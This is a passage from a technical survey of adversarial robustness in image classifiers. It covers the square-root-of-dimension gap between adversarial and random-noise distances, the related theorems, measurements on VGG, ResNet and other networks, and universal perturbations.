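|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, linear | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 | 12 |
| Digits, quadratic | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11 | 12 |
| Digits, cubic | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10 | 12 |
| Photographs, linear | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 | 24 |
| Photographs, quadratic | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24 | 24 |
| Photographs, cubic | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22 | 24 |

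The measured ratios are very close to the square root of d, though rounding makes those for photographs uncertain by more than 10%. The theorem covers only the linear classifiers, but the ratio is nearly the same for the quadratic and cubic ones. On the digits, their adversarial distances are two to three times those of the linear classifiers, and their noise tolerance is larger by almost the same factor.

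### Between random and adversarial

Fawzi and colleagues extended this result in 2016 to semi-random perturbations, where an attacker picks the best perturbation within a randomly chosen subspace of dimension $m$. The attacker can only move along one random line when $m = 1$ and is unrestricted when $m = d$.

Against a flat boundary, the attacker's best choice is to follow the projection of $u$ onto the subspace. The squared length of this projection is a sum of $m$ squared coordinates, each averaging $1/d$, so it is about $m/d$. The distance to the boundary within the subspace is therefore about

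$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\; r.$$

A small amount of choice helps the attacker a lot. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, the perturbation needs to be only 10 times as long as the shortest one. For a 224 by 224 image with $r = 0.09$, that is a length of 0.9, or an average change of about 0.6 grey levels per value, which is too small to see. Fawzi and colleagues restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions, in a subspace with $d/m = 228$. The resulting perturbation was invisible in a photograph and changed its predicted class.

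Their theorem for linear classifiers with $L$ classes states how far the distance can stray from this law. Writing $r_S$ for the length of the semi-random perturbation and choosing any small $\delta$,

$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\,r \;\le\; r_S \;\le\; \sqrt{\zeta_2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\,r$$

with probability of at least $1 - 2(L+1)\delta$. With $a = \ln(1/\delta)/m$ as shorthand, the two constants are given by

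$$\frac{1}{\zeta_1} = 1 + 2\sqrt{a} + 2a, \qquad \frac{1}{\zeta_2} = \max\left\{e^{-2a-1},\; 1 - \sqrt{2 - 2e^{-2a}}\right\}.$$

Neither $\zeta_1$ nor $\zeta_2$ depends on $d$, and both approach 1 as $m$ grows, because a sum of many squared coordinates varies little from one subspace to another. For a single pair of classes, the proof shows that the bounds hold with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, or 90% for $\delta = 0.05$. With $m = d/100$, or about 1,505 dimensions for a 224 by 224 image, the distance is between $9.6r$ and $10.5r$. With $m = 1$, it is between $0.31\sqrt{d}\,r$ and $33\sqrt{d}\,r$. Some of that width is unavoidable, since 90% of random directions actually give distances between $0.51\sqrt{d}\,r$ and $16\sqrt{d}\,r$.

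For a thousand classes and $\delta = 0.05$, the guaranteed probability $1 - 2(L+1)\delta$ is negative, so the theorem as stated guarantees nothing. Reducing $\delta$ to about 0.00005 restores a probability of 90%. For $m = d/100$, this only widens the range to between $9.2r$ and $10.9r$, but for $m = 1$ it raises the upper limit to $33{,}000\sqrt{d}\,r$, which is too large to be useful. However, the proof requires the small $\delta$ only for the lower limit, where any of the thousand classes might be closer than expected. The upper limit depends only on the nearest class, so $33\sqrt{d}\,r$ still holds with a probability of at least 95%.

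### Curved boundaries

To extend the law to curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues needed to measure how sharply a boundary bends. At each boundary point, they fitted the largest possible ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. The curvature $\kappa$ is the inverse of the smallest radius among all these balls, so a flat boundary has $\kappa = 0$. They measured it separately for each pair of classes, because the corners where three classes meet would otherwise make it infinite even for a linear classifier.

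Their second theorem concerns two classes. If

$$\kappa \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2\, r}\cdot\frac{m}{d},$$

then, with probability of at least $1 - 4\delta$, the distance $r_S$ lies between $0.875\sqrt{\zeta_1}\sqrt{d/m}\;r$ and $1.45\sqrt{\zeta_2}\sqrt{d/m}\;r$. These are the limits for a flat boundary with a margin added for the bend. (The full theorem makes the margin shrink with $\kappa$.)

The proof replaces the boundary with the two balls that touch it at the point nearest to the image. A perturbation that enters the ball on the far side has crossed the boundary, which gives the upper limit. The lower limit comes from the ball on the near side, because a perturbation still inside it has not crossed. Both limits are then calculated using trigonometry in the plane that contains the shortest perturbation and the semi-random one.

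The condition becomes stricter as $m$ shrinks because a semi-random perturbation then travels farther sideways before it reaches the boundary. At a sideways distance $h$ from the point of contact, the gap between a sphere of radius $R$ and its tangent plane is about $h^2/2R$. The perturbation reaches that plane at a sideways distance of about $\sqrt{d/m}\;r$, where the gap is about $(d/m)\,r^2/2R$. $R$ must therefore be much larger than $(d/m)\,r/2$ for the gap to be small compared with $r$.

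### How flat is flat enough?

In terms of the radius, the condition is $R \ge 5\,\zeta_2\,(d/m)\,r$. With $\delta = 0.05$, a 224 by 224 colour image and $m = d/100$, $\zeta_2$ is 1.10, so the radius must be at least about $550r$. For $r = 0.09$, that is about 50 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale.

With $m = 1$, $\zeta_2$ is 1,087 and the radius must exceed about $8 \times 10^8\, r$, or 74 million for $r = 0.09$. The legal images form a cube with a diagonal of only 388, and over that distance a sphere of this radius bends by 0.001, about a hundredth of $r$. The theorem therefore applies to pure random noise only if the boundary is practically flat across the whole space of possible images. No one would expect this of a deep network, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about pure noise on real networks, even if the law holds there. Fawzi and colleagues estimated curvature from two-dimensional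 slices of real boundaries and reported that it met their condition at $m = d/1000$, which is still far from $m = 1$.

Much of this strictness comes from the proof. The sideways-distance argument requires a radius well above $75{,}000r$ for $m = 1$, and the theorem's required radius is about 11,000 times larger. Nearly all of the excess comes from $\zeta_2$, which has to allow for directions almost parallel to the boundary.

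But some such condition is necessary, as two boundaries show. In the first, the image's own class fills a ball of radius $550r$, and the image is inside it, at distance $r$ from the surface. In the second, the rival class fills a ball of the same radius, and the image is outside it, also at distance $r$ from the surface. The two boundaries have the same adversarial distance and curvature, and both just satisfy the condition for $m = d/100$.

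| Boundary | Typical distance for $m = d/100$ | Median random-direction distance |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | $10r$ | $575r$ |
| Ball around the image | $9.2r$ | $32r$ |
| Ball beside the image | $11.1r$ | almost never reached |

The semi-random law holds in both cases, as the theorem guarantees. But in a random direction, the distance to the boundary can be 18 times shorter than the square-root law predicts, or infinite. So a small adversarial distance and a moderately flat boundary are not enough to predict noise tolerance.

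The square-root law can also hold when the condition fails badly. The theorem uses the boundary's sharpest bend in any direction, but a random perturbation spreads its sideways movement over all directions, so it is affected by roughly the average bend. For example, if the boundary bends with a radius of $550r$ in 100 of its 150,527 directions and is flat in the rest, the average bend is the same as on a sphere with a radius of about $830{,}000r$. At the median distance of $575r$, this would move the boundary by only about $0.2r$, so the law would still be a good approximation.

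The theorem assumes a smooth boundary, which VGG networks don't have. Their class scores are piecewise linear, so each pairwise boundary consists of flat pieces joined at creases. No ball can touch a crease from the side where the angle is less than 180°, so the curvature there is infinite under this definition. The theorem can at best describe a slightly smoothed version of the boundary, so measurements are needed to determine whether VGG-F and VGG-19 follow the law.

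With more than two classes, Fawzi and colleagues applied the condition to each rival class whose boundary is close enough to matter. The required radius grows in proportion to the distance to that class, so a boundary at $10r$ must be ten times flatter than the nearest one. The guaranteed probability becomes $1 - 4(L+2)\delta$. For a thousand classes, guaranteeing a probability of 90% requires a radius of about $600r$ for the nearest boundary at $m = d/100$, and about $3 \times 10^{15}\,r$ at $m = 1$.

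### Why the nearest boundary is so close

The factor of $\sqrt{d}$ relates two distances, but it doesn't explain why the shorter one is tiny compared with the image. A possible answer comes from networks that haven't learned anything yet. Consider a linear classifier $f(x) = w^\top x$ whose weights point in a random direction. By the same reasoning as before, $w$ is almost perpendicular to the image, so the score has a typical size of only $\|w\|_2\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$. Dividing by $\|w\|_2$ gives the distance to the boundary:

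$$r \approx \frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Random noise must then have about the same norm as the image to change the class, while an adversarial perturbation can be $\sqrt{d}$ times smaller. An average ImageNet image has a norm of about 196 on the 0 to 1 scale, so the formula gives an adversarial perturbation of norm $r \approx 0.5$. This happens to match DeepFool's estimate for CaffeNet, but it is about five times SuperDeepFool's estimate for ResNet-50.

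Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for fully connected networks of fixed depth with random weights, where each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most such networks and most inputs, moving the input a distance of about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$ along the gradient, up to logarithmic factors, reverses the sign of the output. They scaled the input to a norm of $\sqrt{d}$ and showed that the output is then at most about $\sqrt{\ln d}$, and that the gradient stays above a fixed length everywhere near the input. Moving along the gradient therefore changes the output at a steady rate and soon takes it past zero.

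Later proofs removed most of the restrictions on the network's shape:

- Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one gradient step of length about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$ is enough in networks with two layers.
- Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, covered deeper networks by showing that they behave almost like random linear functions near any given input.
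- Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limit on width and allowed many other activation functions. They compared the outputs at the two points directly, without proving that the network is nearly linear between them.
- *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers convolutional networks of any fixed depth and any width, the case closest to VGG.

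These theorems describe what happens as networks become very large, and their constants can be enormous. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires every layer to be wider than a number raised to the power of 240 times the depth, which no real network satisfies. They also found that the result fails if the depth grows fast enough with $d$, because a random network then computes a nearly constant function and has no adversarial perturbations.

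Training changes the weights, and Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear for the same explanation to work. These papers provide little direct evidence. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, with images scaled so that $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d} = 1$. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial perturbation a few units long.

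### Tanay and Griffin's objection

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) disputed Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to make classifiers vulnerable to adversarial examples. A fixed change per pixel can shift a linear score in proportion to $d$, but the score itself also grows in proportion to $d$ if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution. The shift would then remain the same fraction of the score, so a larger image would be no easier to attack.

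Tanay and Griffin tested this with linear support vector machines that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. Enlarging the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels multiplied $d$ by 51. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make 99% of the digits change class, they needed perturbations of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was almost the same, 0.16 and 0.155, and the perturbations looked equally strong.

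They also constructed a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial weakness. Each image was 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and either all black or all white in the right half. The classifier learned to ignore the left half, so the shortest path to the boundary turned the right half grey. That perturbation has a length of 35, and a person would also see the result as halfway between the classes. Because the classifier's boundary is flat, the square-root law still applies, and the median random-direction distance is 148 times the adversarial distance. The ratio alone is therefore not evidence of adversarial weakness.

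Tanay and Griffin argue that a classifier becomes vulnerable when its boundary tilts towards a direction in which the training images hardly vary. Such a tilt barely affects accuracy but brings the boundary close to every image. For the 3s and 7s, they measured the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. The angle was 4° with strong regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting, and 83° with weak regularisation. If the boundary passes midway between the two averages, a tilt of 83° reduces its distance from each to about an eighth of what it would be with no tilt.

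Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard had also rejected linearity as the cause and blamed classifiers that are too inflexible for their task. In their example, images contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, and one class is very slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, but only by brightness, so a perturbation of length 0.1 can fool it. For 2 by 2 images, a quadratic classifier that detects the line's orientation has an adversarial distance of 0.71.

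### Does the score grow with the image?

Tanay and Griffin's argument holds when the weights are aligned with the difference between the classes, as they were for the digits. Each pixel then pushes the score in the same direction on average, so the score grows in proportion to $d$. If the weights are unrelated to the image, the pixels' contributions mostly cancel and the score grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. The contributions of an adversarial perturbation don't cancel, so its effect grows in proportion to $d$, or $\sqrt{d}$ relative to the score.

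*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) showed that standard neural networks start out in this second situation. Designers normally set the initial weights to a size of about one over the square root of a unit's number of inputs, so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. Under this rule, the l2 length of the gradient of each class score doesn't depend on $d$. A fixed change per pixel has an l2 norm proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, so its greatest possible effect on the score also grows like $\sqrt{d}$. Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that it grows like $d$. The proof covers both convolutional and fully connected networks.

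To check whether this holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Copying adds no information, so a network could ignore the extra dimensions. Accuracy was the same at every size, but the gradients still grew like $\sqrt{d}$ and the networks became easier to attack. Adversarial training weakened this growth and, when strong enough, removed it, but accuracy fell somewhat. The dependence on $d$ is therefore a strong tendency of ordinary training rather than a mathematical necessity.

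Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank high-resolution photographs and AI-generated images to between 64 and 400 pixels per side, trained 192 networks, and measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool each network on 90% of the images. If the required perturbation grew in step with the image, as in Tanay and Griffin's digits, this number would stay constant. If the perturbation's length didn't grow at all, as the random-weight formula predicts, the number would fall by a factor of 39 between the smallest and largest images.

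The results lie between the two predictions. On photographs of vegetable seeds, the number fell by a factor of 30 for an adversarially trained EfficientNet, a modern convolutional network, and by a factor of 4.4 for a version that compressed its inputs as JPEGs. The l2 norm of the required perturbation grew from 2.9 to 3.2 for the adversarially trained model and from 0.6 to 1.8 for the JPEG version. Both models were easier to fool on larger images in the sense that each pixel needed to change less, even though the whole perturbation was larger.

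Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also examined a different set of proofs that attribute adversarial weakness to the data. If each class is spread smoothly enough over the space of possible images, almost every image must lie close to the edge of its class, whatever the classifier. But the researchers found that the share of the space occupied by the image classes shrank at least exponentially as $d$ grew, which violates the smoothness assumption. With the measured values, one of the main theorems gives a negative, and therefore uninformative, lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example. They left open whether the effect of image size comes mainly from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

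## The gap measured on VGG-F, VGG-19 and later networks

In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues published their proofs together with the main measurements of how closely VGG networks follow the square-root law. They tested how much longer the shortest class-changing perturbation becomes when it must stay within a random subspace of dimension $m$. Under the law, it should be $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long.

### Searching in random subspaces

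They searched with a modified version of DeepFool, which Moosavi Dezfooli (2019), in *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*, later set out in full. At each step, the algorithm computes the score differences $f'_k$ and gradient differences $w'_k$ as usual, then projects the gradient differences onto the subspace. Writing $P$ for this projection, the estimated distance to the boundary with class $k$ becomes $|f'_k|/\|P w'_k\|_2$, and the step to the nearest boundary $l$ is

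$$r_i = \frac{|f'_l|}{\|P w'_l\|_2^2}\, P w'_l.$$

Every step lies in the subspace, so the whole perturbation does too.

Fawzi and colleagues used 1,000 images per network and drew a new subspace for each image. They divided the length of the perturbation found in the subspace, $r_S$, by the length of the unrestricted one, $r$, and then by the predicted factor:

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}\;\frac{\|r_S\|_2}{\|r\|_2}.$$

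If the law holds, $\beta$ should average about 1. The table gives its mean and standard deviation.

| $m$ | Predicted factor | LeNet (MNIST) | LeNet (CIFAR-10) | VGG-F | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d/4$ | 2 | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| $d/16$ | 4 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.02 ± 0.03 |
| $d/36$ | 6 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.02 ± 0.05 |
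| $d/64$ | 8 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 |
| $d/100$ | 10 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

At $m = d/100$, the perturbations for both VGG networks were on average 10.4 times as long as the unrestricted ones, close to the predicted 10.

However, the measurements stop there, when the attacker still has 1,505 dimensions to choose from on ImageNet. For pure random noise, where $m = 1$, Fawzi and colleagues showed only one example, a photograph of a cauliflower that VGG-F classified as an artichoke after each of three perturbations. The random noise was clearly visible, the perturbation from a 10-dimensional subspace was much fainter, and the unrestricted one was fainter still. The 2016 experiment provides good evidence about perturbations that are mostly random and slightly adversarial, but very little evidence about pure noise.

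### What a flat boundary would give

Even with a flat boundary, $\beta$ would vary, because some random subspaces align more closely with the direction to the boundary than others. For large $m$, the mean of $\beta$ would be about $1 + 3/(4m)$ and its standard deviation about $1/\sqrt{2m}$. The next table compares these predictions with the measurements at $m = d/100$. For the two LeNets, it uses the exact mean and standard deviation, since the approximations are poor when $m$ is small.

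| Network | $m$ | Flat boundary | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 8 | 1.11 ± 0.32 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 31 | 1.02 ± 0.13 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F | 1,505 | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19 | 1,505 | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

LeNet on MNIST fits well. Random eight-dimensional subspaces would produce almost all of its large spread. Its mean is slightly low, probably because there are nine other classes, so a subspace that misses the nearest boundary may still contain a short path to another one.

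The VGG results differ from the flat prediction in both mean and spread. With 1,000 images, the standard error of VGG-19's mean is 0.0025, so its excess of 0.04 over the prediction can't be due to chance. The spread is three to four times the predicted value. Random subspaces explain little of it, so the ratio itself must vary by 6% to 8% from image to image.

A boundary that bends away from the image would increase the mean, and differences in bending between images would increase the spread. But a constant bend doesn't fit the VGG columns. A 4% excess at $m = d/100$ would require a boundary radius of about $1{,}250r$. The excess would then shrink in proportion to $d/m$ and be only 0.6% at $m = d/16$, where the measured excess is 2%. Inaccuracy in the search is another possible cause. DeepFool's overshoot, typically about 10% on ResNet-18, won't be the same in the two searches, and this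 could account for a spread of this size.

### What DeepFool's overestimate does to the ratio

DeepFool's distances can be several times too long, but this doesn't necessarily distort $\beta$. If DeepFool overestimates the unrestricted distance by a factor of $a$ and the distance within the subspace by a factor of $b$, the measured ratio is $b/a$ times the true one, so the errors cancel when $a$ and $b$ are equal.

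There is some reason to expect them to be similar, but it also weakens the evidence. A random projection shortens almost any gradient difference by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/m}$, so the first steps of the two searches have nearly the predicted ratio regardless of where the real boundary is. Only the later steps and the check that the class has changed depend on the boundary. DeepFool often needs fewer than three steps, so part of the agreement in the table comes from the method itself.

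The later steps still provide a real test. When $m = d/100$, a search in the subspace travels ten times as far, and the total lengths would not stay in proportion if the network behaved very differently over that distance. Repeating the experiment with an attack such as SuperDeepFool or FMN instead of DeepFool would be a stronger test.

The errors can no longer cancel when the random distance comes from a line search, which can be almost exact. For the ordinary ResNet-50, DeepFool's median distance was 0.31 and SuperDeepFool's was 0.09. If 0.09 is correct and the flat-boundary law holds, the median random-direction distance is 52. Dividing 52 by DeepFool's 0.31 gives a ratio of only 168, or $0.43\sqrt{d}$, instead of 575. Ratios that combine a line search with DeepFool therefore understate the gap.

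### Uniform noise on VGG-19

In 2018, Franceschi and colleagues made a mixed comparison of this kind using pure noise. For VGG-19, they compared DeepFool's estimate of the adversarial distance with the noise tolerance, which is the smallest noise scale that changes a share $\varepsilon$ of predictions.

Their theory covers noise drawn uniformly from an $\ell_p$ ball, the set of all perturbations whose $\ell_p$ norm is at most some limit. With $p = 1$, most of the noise falls on a small share of the pixels. With $p = \infty$, every value changes by an independent amount between two limits, much like the error from rounding pixel values. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, they proved that the noise tolerance divided by the adversarial distance, both measured in the $\ell_p$ norm, is a constant times

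$$d^{1/p}\,\frac{\|w\|_q}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad q = \frac{p}{p-1},$$

where the constant lies between limits that depend only on $\varepsilon$. For $p = 2$, the expression is $\sqrt{d}$ whatever the weights. For $p = \infty$, it is $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, which depends on how many input values the classifier uses. A classifier that looks at a single value gets a ratio of 1 and gains nothing from the high dimension. If the weights point in a random direction, the ratio is about $0.8\sqrt{d}$.

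Assuming random weights, Franceschi and colleagues proposed a formula for the noise tolerance:

$$0.72\,\sqrt{d}\left(\frac{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{2p-1}{2p-2}\right)}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right)^{1-1/p} \times \text{adversarial distance},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. They obtained the constant 0.72 from a linear classifier that separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 1,000 test images and $\varepsilon = 1.5\%$. For this classifier, they could calculate the adversarial distance exactly. The formula gives $0.51\sqrt{d}$ for $p = 2$ and $0.41\sqrt{d}$ for $p = \infty$.

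They then applied it to VGG-19 with the same constant and $\varepsilon$, and reported that it accurately predicted the measured noise tolerance on 200 ImageNet images for each value of $p$. This is the most direct evidence that a VGG network's tolerance to pure noise follows the square-root law.

A good fit between the formula and the measurements also makes it unlikely that DeepFool's distances for VGG-19 are as much as four times too long. With a single flat boundary and exact distances, the ratio for $p = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 1.5\%$ would be $0.46\sqrt{d}$. Distances four times too long would reduce the measured ratio to $0.12\sqrt{d}$, far below the formula's $0.51\sqrt{d}$. An error that large could still be consistent with a good fit if the boundary also bent away from the images, making the network unusually tolerant of noise.

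An error by a factor of 1.5 is harder to rule out, because Franceschi and colleagues plotted the fit without listing the numbers, and the formula is approximate. For $p = \infty$, a flat boundary with random weights gives $0.64\sqrt{d}$, more than 1.5 times the formula's value.

The results extend beyond linear classifiers if the boundary near an image stays between two parallel planes, one slightly nearer to the image than the closest boundary point and the other slightly farther. If the planes are a fraction $\gamma$ of the adversarial distance on either side of that point, the limits on the ratio widen by factors of $1-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. This condition suits VGG networks better than the one from 2016 because it allows creases in the boundary. It is still demanding, since the boundary must stay between the planes as far out as the noise reaches, which is roughly 180 times the adversarial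 distance for $\varepsilon = 1.5\%$.

### Rounding and noise on bright pixels

The case $p = \infty$ applies to storing an image with fewer grey levels, because this rounds every value and the rounding errors behave roughly like uniform noise of up to half a step in either direction. The formula implies that VGG-19 should tolerate a step about 315 times as large as the adversarial distance in the maximum norm.

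Franceschi and colleagues tested this on 8,000 images and found the prediction was a good approximation. Most images kept their class when rounded to as few as eight levels (3 bits) per value, even though this visibly degraded them. The rounding included dithering, which scatters the errors so that they don't form visible bands. Eight levels are about 32 grey levels apart, so by the formula an image that just tolerates this rounding would have an adversarial distance of only 0.1 grey levels.

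The analysis of Gaussian noise allows its strength to vary between pixels. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the noise, scaled so that its diagonal entries sum to 1. The ratio is a constant times $\|w\|_2/\|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\|_2$. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, this quotient is $\sqrt{d}$. It is larger when the noise falls mainly on pixels that barely affect the classifier's output, and smaller when it falls on pixels that affect the output a lot.

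In the test described earlier, which added noise only to the brightest pixels of 30,000 images, the theory predicted ratios between $0.5\sqrt{d}$ and $2\sqrt{d}$ for VGG-19. Most averages were in this range, but those for images with many bright pixels could exceed the upper limit. Franceschi and colleagues suggested that bright pixels often belong to the background, so the direction to the boundary isn't random with respect to them. If DeepFool overestimated the adversarial distances here, the true ratios were even higher.

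### One perturbation for all images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the predicted class of most images. It depends on the network but not on the image, so it is a useful intermediate case between adversarial perturbations and random noise.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built such patterns with DeepFool. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images and adds the current pattern to each. If the class doesn't change, DeepFool finds a small extra perturbation that changes it, and the algorithm adds this to the pattern. Whenever the pattern exceeds the length limit, the algorithm scales it back. It makes several passes through the set and stops when the pattern fools enough of the images.

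They used 10,000 training images and tested the patterns on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table shows the share of validation images whose predicted class changed when the pattern's l2 norm was limited to 2,000 on the 0 to 255 scale, and when each value could change by at most 10 grey levels.

| Network | l2 norm up to 2,000 | Up to 10 grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
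| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

"Universal adversarial perturbations" compares universal perturbations with random noise of equal norm only on CaffeNet. At a norm of 2,000, the universal perturbation changed the class of about 85% of images, while random noise changed 10%. VGG-F would probably give a similar result. For VGG-16 and VGG-19, the paper reports results for universal perturbations but not for random noise.

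Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put $\sqrt{d}\,r$, the square-root law's scale for random noise, at about 20,000 for most images, which implies an adversarial distance $r$ of about 52. A universal perturbation is roughly 40 times as long as one made for a particular image, but only a tenth of the scale for random noise. Noise that short would almost never push an image across a single flat boundary, so the 10% of images that changed class were presumably much closer to a boundary than most. The figure of 52 is well below the 135 implied by DeepFool's published average for CaffeNet. A few distant images may have raised that average, or it may have been calculated using image norms measured after subtracting the average colour.

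Universal perturbations can be this short because the directions to the boundary are similar for different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a small number of dimensions captured much of the variation in the directions of DeepFool's perturbations across many images. A random vector of norm 2,000 drawn from the 100 most important dimensions changed the class of 38% of new images, nearly four times as many as ordinary random noise. High dimension therefore gives much less protection against noise confined to these sensitive directions, even when the noise is chosen without looking at the image.

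Perturbations made for the deeper VGG networks also work well on other networks. With the limit of 10 grey levels, the perturbation for VGG-19 fooled every other network in the table on at least 53% of images. Perturbations made for GoogLeNet or CaffeNet fooled VGG-16 and VGG-19 on only about 40% of images.

Training VGG-F on universal perturbations gave it limited protection. After five extra epochs on a mix of clean and perturbed images, a newly computed perturbation still fooled the network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. A second round of training raised the fooling rate to 80.0%.

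Much stronger patterns than those built with DeepFool are possible. *FG-UAP* (2022) reports fooling rates of 98.45% for VGG-16 and 97.77% for VGG-19, compared with 78.3% and 77.8% for the DeepFool method. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) describes a method that uses no training images and still reached an average fooling rate of 69% across networks that included VGG-F, VGG-16 and VGG-19.

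### VGG among eighteen ImageNet models

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared the adversarial distances of 18 ImageNet models, from AlexNet to NASNet. They used the C&W attack for l2 distances and an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method for the maximum norm, rather than DeepFool. Both attacks pushed each image towards a randomly chosen class. The resulting distances are longer than those to the nearest boundary, so they aren't comparable with DeepFool's, but they can be used to rank the models.

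More accurate models tended to be easier to fool. VGG-16 and VGG-19 were among six models on the frontier of this trade-off, meaning that no other model beat them on both accuracy and robustness. Su and colleagues fitted a line to the six models, with the maximum-norm distance falling in proportion to the logarithm of the classification error:

$$\text{distance} = 0.029\,\ln(\text{error}) + 0.062.$$

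The line gives 0.038 for AlexNet (43.1% error), 0.026 for VGG-19, 0.018 for ResNet-152 and 0.011 for NASNet. By this measure, fooling VGG-19 takes about two-thirds as much change as fooling AlexNet and more than twice as much as fooling NASNet.

Su and colleagues' l2 comparison is less reliable because they divided each l2 norm by the number of pixels to account for different image sizes. When every value changes by the same amount, the norm grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, so this division makes models with larger inputs look weaker. For example, Inception-v3 takes 299 by 299 images, so if its l2 adversarial distance equaled VGG-19's before the division, its score would be 44% lower.

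Su and colleagues also tested perturbations made for one model on each of the others. Those made for VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred best under every attack, while those made for most other models worked mainly on models in the same family. Su and colleagues suggested that this is because later networks all build on VGG's plain convolutional design. Universal perturbations also transferred better from VGG-16 and VGG-19 to other networks than from other networks to these two.

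Su and colleagues didn't measure tolerance to random noise, so their results don't give the ratio for any model. On ImageNet-C, though, Gaussian noise raised ResNet-50's error slightly less than VGG-19's. If ResNets tolerate noise about as well as VGG networks but smaller adversarial perturbations fool them, the gap is wider for ResNets.

### ResNet-50

Moosavi Dezfooli applied the subspace version of DeepFool to a ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet images, choosing the subspaces by frequency instead of at random. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad, smooth variations in brightness to fine detail. Each subspace contained a 10-by-10 block of these patterns, and the blocks ran from the lowest frequencies to the highest.

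The measure was almost the same as $\beta$, so a random subspace should give a value close to 1. Instead, the value depended strongly on frequency, rising from its lowest point for the smoothest patterns towards the highest frequencies. In one example, a perturbation made of smooth patterns was invisible, while one made of the finest patterns was easy to see. The $\sqrt{d/m}$ law therefore applies to directions unrelated to the network, and can fail badly for subspaces chosen in another way. Ordinary Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so very little of it falls on the smooth patterns to which ResNet-50 is most sensitive, and blurred noise of the same length should cause more errors.

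Combining results from two studies of ResNet-50 gives a rough check on pure noise. If every image is assumed to have SuperDeepFool's median distance of 0.09, the formula for one flat boundary predicts that the five strengths of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C would change the class in 13% to 41% of draws, or 29% on average. The measured error rose from 24% to 71%, so at least 47% of predictions must have changed. Strong noise therefore harms ResNet-50 more than a single flat boundary would suggest, and the many rival classes are a likely reason.

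None of these experiments included a transformer. The noise scores that Kim and colleagues reported for vision transformers aren't enough to calculate the ratio, which also requires the same models' adversarial distances.

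## The shape of the decision boundary around an image

A few sharp bends in the decision boundary barely affect how much random noise a classifier tolerates, but they could matter much more for an attack, because the attacker chooses the direction of the change. Several groups have tried to map these bends, mostly on CIFAR-10, whose small images keep the calculations manageable.

### Measuring curvature at a boundary point

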